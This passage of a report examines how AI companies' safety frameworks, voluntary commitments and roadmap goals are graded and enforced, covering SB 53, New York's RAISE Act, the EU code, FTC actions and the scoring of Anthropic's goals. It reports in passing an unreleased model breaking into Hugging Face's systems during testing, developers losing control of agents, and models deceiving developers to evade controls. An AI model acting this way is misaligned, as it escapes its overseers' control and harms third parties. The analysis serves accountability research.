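Each criterion gets one of six grades. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the effort is clearly proportionate to the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and an F means almost every part needs work. Graders could be outside researchers answering a survey, experts who revise their grades after discussing them, or auditors with access to confidential information. Alaga and colleagues didn't grade any real companies, and they admit that adjacent grades may be hard to tell apart.

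Their rubric and SaferAI's can score the same commitment in opposite ways. SaferAI's would give a promise to stop training at the first sign of danger higher marks for its firmness, while theirs could give it lower marks for feasibility because it would be so hard to keep. Marking it down seems right for a reader who wants to predict what a company will do, but a regulator who wants to know what she can hold the company to should care more about the firmness.

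The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including current harms, research and the treatment of whistleblowers. Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

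Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in the index but one percentage point lower in SaferAI's study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta wrote more explicitly about how its models could cause disasters and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary phrases. The index also gives companies credit for practices they follow but don't promise in their frameworks.

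A one-percentage-point gap is small. On a criterion of average weight, moving a company from 25 to 50 per cent changes its total by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead. The researchers say the distinction between those two scores is not always clear.

Even the index's grades for frameworks don't depend only on what companies have written. Z.ai hasn't published a framework but got a D- in that area, a grade the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to the regulations the company faces in China. The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. But the index is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its experts had seen Anthropic's version 3.0 and still ranked the company first, though they recommended that it restore its commitment to pause.

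### Promises that depend on competitors

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI wrote in April 2025, when it announced the current version of its framework, that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". This clause is less drastic, since it concerns only the level of safeguards.

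OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still links to that announcement, although the company had said two weeks earlier that it would revise the framework.

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". It doesn't finish the comparison, but presumably means more protective than the rival's. If the lower safeguards came to light, an outsider could easily tell if OpenAI had broken its promise to acknowledge the change publicly. The other three conditions depend mainly on OpenAI's own assessment.

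The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anybody make a weapon. People who want that help can already get it, so OpenAI would add little risk by loosening its own filters. That reasoning could be sound for one company once, but if four companies follow it in turn, each compares itself with a world that the previous ones have made more dangerous, and each finds that its own step adds little risk. The promise to remain more protective than the rival only keeps OpenAI's safeguards somewhere above those of the least careful company. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves.

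Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was one of the critics.

Other companies build the comparison with competitors into their thresholds. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of the attacks Meta worries about. If a competitor's model already enables that attack, Meta's model may never reach the threshold, and Meta has no adjustment to announce. A reader looking only for clauses that mention competitors would miss this. OpenAI's clause is better in one respect, because it requires the company to tell people when it relaxes its requirements.

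A company can also make stopping development conditional on its rivals' behaviour. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. Neither company had specified what would trigger such a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so these statements rule out almost nothing as commitments.

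There is a reasonable argument for letting a company's commitments depend on what its competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, points out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the company then loses its customers and influence, its stricter commitment may not have protected anyone. This is a better argument for an agreement between companies, or a law, than for letting each company decide when to relax its own rules, although a company writing its framework today can't count on either.

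### The case for flexibility

Strict rules can also produce the wrong result when no competitor is involved. Under the last draft of the invented commitment above, a model whose true failure rate was 0.8 per cent would exceed the limit by chance in nearly one round of tests in five. The company would then have to withdraw a model that met its standard. If the commitment allowed some discretion, the company could repeat the test first.

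Companies also have to write rules for abilities that don't exist yet. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Then, during testing, an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A detailed rule based on OpenAI's earlier beliefs could also have left the model unmonitored.

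After the incident, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at or above a certain level of ability use tools. It did this without first rewriting its framework, and estimated that the monitoring would take roughly a fifth as much computing power as the training and tests themselves. A firm commitment would also have allowed this, because a company can always do more than it promised. Flexibility matters most when the promised safeguard turns out to be useless, or takes so many resources that it crowds out a better one.

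Strict promises also give a company reasons to avoid triggering them, as Karnofsky found under Anthropic's old policy. Legal liability may also lead a company's lawyers to prefer "may" to "will" when drafting a framework. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

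They also accept that vague and changing commitments may suit a framework that mainly helps a company learn to manage new risks. They judge that current frameworks are better for this learning than for letting regulators and the public hold a company to its commitments, a purpose for which such wording is a problem. California's law and the EU's code of practice, however, increasingly rely on frameworks for that purpose.

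A company can get some of the benefits of both by staying flexible about its safeguards and strict about disclosure. For example, it could reserve the right to replace a filter but promise to publish its reasons beforehand and let an outside auditor check that the replacement works. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues give credit for outside audits even where the public commitment is less firm. They also contrast the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's long public defence of version 3.0. Anthropic gave up a much bigger commitment than either company, but its critics could at least read and dispute its reasons.

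## What happens when a company does not do what it wrote?

Until 2026, an AI company that broke a promise in its framework risked little beyond its reputation. Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, and other governments have passed similar rules. No court seems to have decided yet whether a company broke its framework, so outsiders learn about possible breaches mostly from the companies themselves and from critics who read their documents closely.

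### What California requires

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Most of its duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

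The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of its model files, but the law doesn't prescribe what the approach should be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

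When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, with their results. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

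Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The amount depends on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. A California State Assembly analysis of the final text shows that amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for good faith. Another Assembly analysis describes an earlier version that required yearly outside audits, from 2030, of whether companies were following their own protocols, but the enacted law doesn't require any audits.

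In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies check their claims. Without audits, much of the checking depends on employees, whom the law protects if they report violations, and on people like Johnston who compare one document with another.

### What would count as a violation?

The law doesn't define what counts as failing to comply with a framework. If a company wrote only that it "may consider" restricting a model, it is hard to see how it could fail to comply, so companies have an incentive to write vaguely unless the state insists on detail. According to Ziosi, one of the choices California makes in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with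 ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment.

Descriptions of current practice, such as "We review every release", don't normally bind a company. But under SB 53, a company must write a document describing what it does and then comply with that document. A description in the document therefore probably becomes a duty, at least until the company amends it. An aspiration probably doesn't, since a company that says it aims to test every model complies as long as it really has that aim.

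It is also unclear how to count violations. Suppose a company promises to assess four dangers for every new model and skips all four for three models. That could be one violation, three or twelve, so the maximum fine could range from $1 million to $12 million.

The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so the text of the law gives no defence to a company that leaves out a safeguard because it honestly misread its own framework. A court might still treat the violation as less severe. Because a company can publish a change up to 30 days after making it, outsiders may not know for a month which rules applied on a particular day.

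### Which document is the legal one?

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would comply with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later was therefore in a document it did not regard as legally binding.

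A court might not accept that division. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. The Attorney General could argue that a company with two such documents has to follow both. The company would reply that the law refers to the framework the company published to comply, and that punishing it for voluntary promises would lead it to stop making them.

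SB 53's ban on false statements applies whether or not they appear in the legal document. Anthropic could be liable for publishing a materially false test result about a catastrophic risk in a system card, a Risk Report or a blog post. The law therefore covers findings more widely than commitments, which probably bind a company only when they are in the legal document.

OpenAI also has two documents, and this has already caused a dispute. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, it wrote that it would assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign the model one of three tiers for each risk. According to Forlini, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving tiers for any of them. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead.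 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer Frontier Governance Framework "explains how those safety and security practices align with specific regulatory requirements". But if the newer framework is the document that SB 53 requires, OpenAI has to comply with it, whatever its reason for writing it. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers and kept them private, but the law also requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. On these facts the Midas Project seems to have the better argument.

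### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, compares California's law, SB 53, with laws in New York and Illinois that also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company that breaks one promise could therefore face claims in more than one state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* compared it with SB 53 when both were still bills, and noted that New York gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California. The RAISE Act kept the 72-hour deadline, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation.

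The European Union's rules are more prescriptive. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do so. The code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. But the Act's duties apply to all of them, so a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

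A company that follows the code must write a framework, implement it, and send the EU's AI Office both the framework and a report on each model. Unlike SB 53, the code lists four dangers that every signatory must assess, the same four that appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The code also requires measurable risk tiers. OpenAI probably wrote its tiers with the EU in mind, but a Californian watchdog has since held the company to them.

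Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission also sees more than the public does, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to manage the risk. Outsiders may therefore see little of what the EU's system does, even if it works well.

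### Misleading the public

Older laws against deceiving customers can also apply to safety claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It has often used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The test depends on how a reasonable person would understand the words. Such a person could read "We do not deploy" such models as a promise, so it may not help the company to argue that the sentence is technically only a description. A vague claim about taking safety seriously would be harder to challenge.

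CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that either company did anything wrong. Even if the FTC later finds wrongdoing, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can instead get an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it.

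States have similar laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack in which its models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

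The complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, possibly because SB 53 doesn't clearly cover the attack. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The older laws don't have those limits, and a claim that OpenAI misled people doesn't depend on what its framework required.

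In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as objecting that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may well be true, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself told them. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

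Florida had sued in June, also partly over deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

### Pledges without penalties

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, undergo independent audits, and have a board-level committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it.

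| Rule | What a company must do | Who can act on a breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | The state's Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, by following the code or otherwise | The European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
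| US law on deceptive practices | Avoid misleading customers | The FTC | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| White House pact of 2026 | Monitor models and accept audits | Nobody | None |

Even an unenforceable pledge could matter in court, because a company that signs the pact, advertises that it has signed and then skips the audits may have misled its customers. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC, the agency that would bring such a case.

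Before the pact, seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, and another nine had joined by July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have kept those promises without doing anything. When the second group of companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

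### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

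OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent. Anthropic got 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least fifteen months before. The average was a little over half.

These percentages are not rates of compliance. A company that protected its models perfectly and published nothing about it would score zero for security. The companies hadn't promised to publish such evidence, except under the one commitment that concerned public reporting, and publishing details of security can itself be unwise. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' files against theft, and it would be a mistake to conclude that eleven companies left them unprotected. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in their abstract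 and 22.9 in their results. Only 17 fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

Points can also be too easy to get. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

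Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to "advance privacy". The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and published a reason for every score, so readers can redo any that look wrong. The study is good evidence of how much each company had told the public by the end of 2024. It is much weaker evidence of what the companies had done, and it can't show whether they would have done the same without the commitments.

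### When the wording decides

Individual cases can show more, because a reader can compare the exact promise with what happened. Two cases from xAI differ mainly in whether the promise had a date. xAI broke the dated promise in a small but clear way. In February 2025, it published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that the deadline had passed without one, and xAI published its framework in August.

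xAI then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. At the Seoul summit in 2024, xAI had committed to report publicly on what its models can do and where they fall short, but the commitment had no deadline. The card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the model. A critic can say that a safety report is of little use once millions of people have the model, while xAI can say that it did report. Under SB 53 there would be less to argue about, since a developer now has to publish its report before or at the same time as the release.

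In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded that the model lacked this autonomy.

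OpenAI's reading makes sense as a safety rule, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. But OpenAI explained this reading in the system card released with the model, when it already needed the exemption. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. So even if the framework meant what OpenAI says it did, the company had to make an uncertain finding in its own favour to release the model without the safeguards.

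Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. That would have required one sentence and a published justification. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Anthropic itself reported a larger case in its August Risk Report, which *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) draws on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logs, so nobody reviewed the traffic at the time. Outside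 vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

Anthropic later had one of its models check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the model. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its word, but it is fairly reassuring about how much harm the gap did, though that depends on how well the model recognised dangerous requests.

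Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force for most of that period, allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and keeping logs, gave the same level of assurance. The contractor platforms had poor vetting and no logs, so they look like a breach. If Anthropic found the same gap under version 3.4, it could comply with the clause on safeguards described in Risk Reports just by disclosing the gap.

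### When a promise came due

The filters that were switched off existed because Anthropic had acted on an earlier promise. In May 2025, it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level at which its old policy required ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them. The promised protections applied to most users but, for eleven months, not to the contractors, so Anthropic kept the commitment only in part.

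Simpler promises are easier to check. Anthropic's August Risk Report arrived within six months of the one in February, as its policy requires.

The two best-known pauses of 2026 are less useful as evidence that companies keep their promises. In August, OpenAI responded to Astra by announcing a pause in only some of its internal work, although people sometimes describe this as a pause in training. By September, it had classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks and released it. The framework's rule on halting development therefore applied, and OpenAI itself judges whether its new controls were good enough to satisfy the rule.

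Anthropic's pause in releasing new models, which Eadicicco reported in November, seems to be one of the steps that Amodei calls voluntary. If no clause in its policy required the pause, Anthropic did more than it had promised. That is good to know, but it doesn't show what Anthropic will do when a promise requires something it would rather avoid.

### Why nobody can calculate a compliance rate

The percentage of commitments a company has kept can be misleading, because it depends on what counts as a commitment and ignores how much each one matters. Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports could count as one commitment or as a new one every few months. Counting each report separately, a company that published 19 reports on time but ignored its single promise to stop training a dangerous model would have kept 95 per cent of its commitments, despite breaking the most important one.

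Many of the important promises apply only under conditions that have never occurred, or the company decides whether they have. Companies can also remove a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

The known cases are also a biased sample. The Midas Project looks for breaches and has no reason to announce that a company filed a report on time. Breaches inside a company may stay secret, and disclosing them can make a more open company look worse. Anthropic's missing filters are public because Anthropic looked for the problem and described it, so a rival that had the same problem but never checked would look more compliant.

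A narrower count could cover only promises to publish a document by a certain date and show how many companies kept them. xAI would have one failure and Anthropic at least one success. This would be a fair measure of punctuality, but companies that publish on time may not be more willing to stop a profitable model.

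## How can a stated goal be graded?

A company can't break an aspiration the way it can break a promise, but outsiders can still check whether the company achieved it. If someone says she hopes to pass her driving test in June, her friends can find out by July whether she passed. They can also ask whether she had booked any lessons and how likely she thought she was to pass.

The same sort of questions work for a company's goals:

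- Does the goal name an end that somebody could measure?
- Does it have a date?
- Is a particular person or team responsible for it?
- Has the company set aside people and money for it?
- Has the company stated its chance of success?
- Will the company publish the outcome, even if it fails?

Nobody can grade a goal that lacks a measurable end and a date, because the company can always say it is still working on it. The other four questions affect how much a reader learns from the grade.

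### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is a good test case because Anthropic set most of its goals in February 2026 and several have since come due. Under its framework, Anthropic must report whether it meets the goals, keep old versions of the roadmap online, and discuss any missed goals in its Risk Reports. Anthropic wants the goals to be a "forcing function" that pushes departments to cooperate on safety work that may conflict with commercial priorities.

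These are the goals that Anthropic has closed, with the dates and confidence it gave in its archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Met; Anthropic reported on 2 April that two had begun |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Met on 29 March |
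| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Declared met on 8 July |
| Work out what extreme security would require | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | None stated | "Broadly achieved" after a postponement |
| Build a prototype that shows which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None stated | Declared met |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
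| Find ways around its own filters as well as outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Declared met as of 6 October |

Three of the February goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to automate its investigations of people who misuse its models, and to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work. By 1 July 2027, it aims to finish a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October it added two policy proposals to its goals, one on how governments can support independent evaluators, due on 15 December 2026, and one on the pace of AI development, due a month later.

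All of these goals have dates, but some are hard to measure. A "strong majority" could mean 60 per cent or 90. Anthropic can hardly miss the goal on the pace of development, because it can meet it by either publishing a proposal or explaining why it decided not to. In the archive, Anthropic names no owner or budget for the closed goals, although its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the whole framework, including whether it gets enough resources.

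Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the extreme-security study, saying it wanted the resources for more urgent security work. The stated reason is a choice about priorities rather than an inability to do the study, but outsiders can't easily tell which it was, since a project that is behind schedule is an obvious place to take people from. Anthropic also displayed the new deadline as 15 September for almost three months before correcting it as a typing error. That explanation is credible because the change log had given 30 September all along.

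Anthropic did least well on its goal for Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. It had planned to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal change. In July it decided that the 90 days would start only when it deployed a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change can give it more time to update the public text.

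By October, Anthropic had kept the public text up to date and was using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in its assessments. It had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. This is a reasonable ground for stopping if the checks worked, but faulty checks could also have found nothing new.

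### The red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's in-house red-teaming had to be at least as good at finding jailbreaks (ways past a model's filters) as the hundreds of participants in its reward scheme combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. The test would be a report on whether Anthropic's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the participants'.

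On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal nearly three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the reward schemes it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of filters, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants took weeks or months.

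This result is unlikely to be luck, even though the 24 pairs aren't independent (a technique that beats one generation of filters may well beat the next). But the comparison doesn't quite match the goal. Anthropic compared its system with only the best human submission in each pair, rather than with everything the participants found. Fixing the filters requires knowing about every weakness, so a crowd that finds 20 mediocre jailbreaks could be more useful than a system that finds one excellent one. The comparison also covered only the filters for biological weapons, while the goal included chemical weapons too.

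Anthropic set the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and judged the result. It said it would publish a more detailed account later. Its framework provides for a yearly third-party review, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments. That team could probably check the red-teaming result, though its risk assessments need not do so. Until someone checks it, a fair grade would be "probably met for biological weapons, on the company's own evidence".

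Meeting the goal is also not enough to achieve its purpose, which was to position Anthropic to stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, judging by the August report, the UK government's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. If so, a system that beats the reward scheme may still be worse than the best human attackers.

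A goal can also meet its calendar deadline but come too late for the danger it was meant to address. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's plan to complete four pieces of work, including the red-teaming, "by the time models reach this threshold", meaning the one for automated AI research. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, though not with its newest released model. It had finished the red-teaming by then, but the goal on recording and analysing its AI development work wasn't due until January. Mowshowitz doubts that even full success on all four would be enough, and calls the goals "inadequate but useful".

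### Scoring goals as forecasts

When a company states its chance of meeting a goal, it makes a forecast that readers can score. The usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50 per cent every time always scores 0.25, without telling anyone anything useful.

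Anthropic's score for the red-teaming goal depends on what probability it meant by "moderate confidence", which it never published. If the phrase means 60 per cent, a met goal scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and a missed one scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. If it means 85 per cent, the scores are about 0.02 and 0.72.

Squaring the difference gives a company its best expected score when it reports the probability it believes. Lower scores are better, and a company with a true 60 per cent chance of success will average 0.24 if it says 60 per cent and 0.33 if it says 90. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, however, so even a perfect forecaster gets little credit for moderate confidence.

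Anthropic gave separate confidence levels for three parts of the Constitution goal, so each part counts as a forecast. Anthropic's record on these forecasts can be scored by assuming that "high" means 90 per cent and "moderate" means 60 per cent.

| Forecast | Assumed probability | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start security research projects | 90% | Met: 0.01 | Met: 0.01 |
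| Report on data retention | 90% | Met: 0.01 | Met: 0.01 |
| Red-teaming | 60% | Met: 0.16 | Met: 0.16 |
| Constitution: public text and checks on training data | 60% | Met: 0.16 | Missed: 0.36 |
| Constitution: assessments using interpretability | 60% | Met: 0.16 | Met: 0.16 |
| Constitution: other assessments | 90% | Met: 0.01 | Missed: 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.085 | 0.25 |

Anthropic forecast its own progress well under the generous reading, but under the strict reading it did no better than someone who always says 50 per cent. Both columns use the same facts and differ only in how they judge a goal that Anthropic partly met and then retired. More than half of the strict total comes from the last forecast, where Anthropic was highly confident but, by its own account, did less testing than it had intended.

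### Few goals and easy goals

Even if everyone agreed on the outcomes, six forecasts would provide little evidence about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she gives a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time. On the generous reading, Anthropic has met all three of its moderate-confidence forecasts. A company with a true success rate of 60 per cent would meet all three 22 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 90 per cent would do so 73 per cent of the time, so three successes can't settle which rate is Anthropic's.

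With 50 such forecasts, a well-calibrated company would usually meet between 23 and 37 of them, so a reader could start to identify a badly calibrated company. At its present rate, Anthropic would need more than a decade to reach 50. The goals also compete for the same staff, so they may succeed or fail together, and 50 of them would provide less evidence than 50 independent forecasts.

Easy goals make the score look better. Suppose a company gives itself a 95 per cent chance on each of nine easy goals, such as writing an internal report, and a 60 per cent chance on one hard goal. If it meets the easy goals and misses the hard one, its average score is still excellent, at about 0.04. Weather forecasters can't improve their scores this way because they don't choose the weather, but a company chooses its goals, decides how hard to work on them, and often decides what counts as success.

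Outsiders could forecast how likely a company is to meet each goal on the day the company announces it. Meeting a goal they had given a 30 per cent chance would be a much greater achievement than meeting one they had given 95 per cent. Anthropic says it wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, so it should expect to miss some. A long unbroken run of success at "moderate confidence" would suggest that its goals were too easy or its grading too lenient.

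### What happened to corporate climate targets

AI companies have only a short record of public goals, but many other companies set targets years ago for cutting their carbon emissions by 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced the targets of 1,041 firms. Of these firms, 88 (8.5 per cent) missed their targets, and the targets of another 320 (31 per cent) disappeared. The remaining 633 (61 per cent) apparently met theirs.

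*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) describes how Finnair, Finland's national airline, handled its target for 2020. When that year arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention the target, and the airline had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

The share of firms that succeeded is 88 per cent if we leave out the missing targets and 61 per cent if we count them as failures. Some of the firms that succeeded may not have tried very hard, because the pandemic grounded aircraft and closed factories in 2020.

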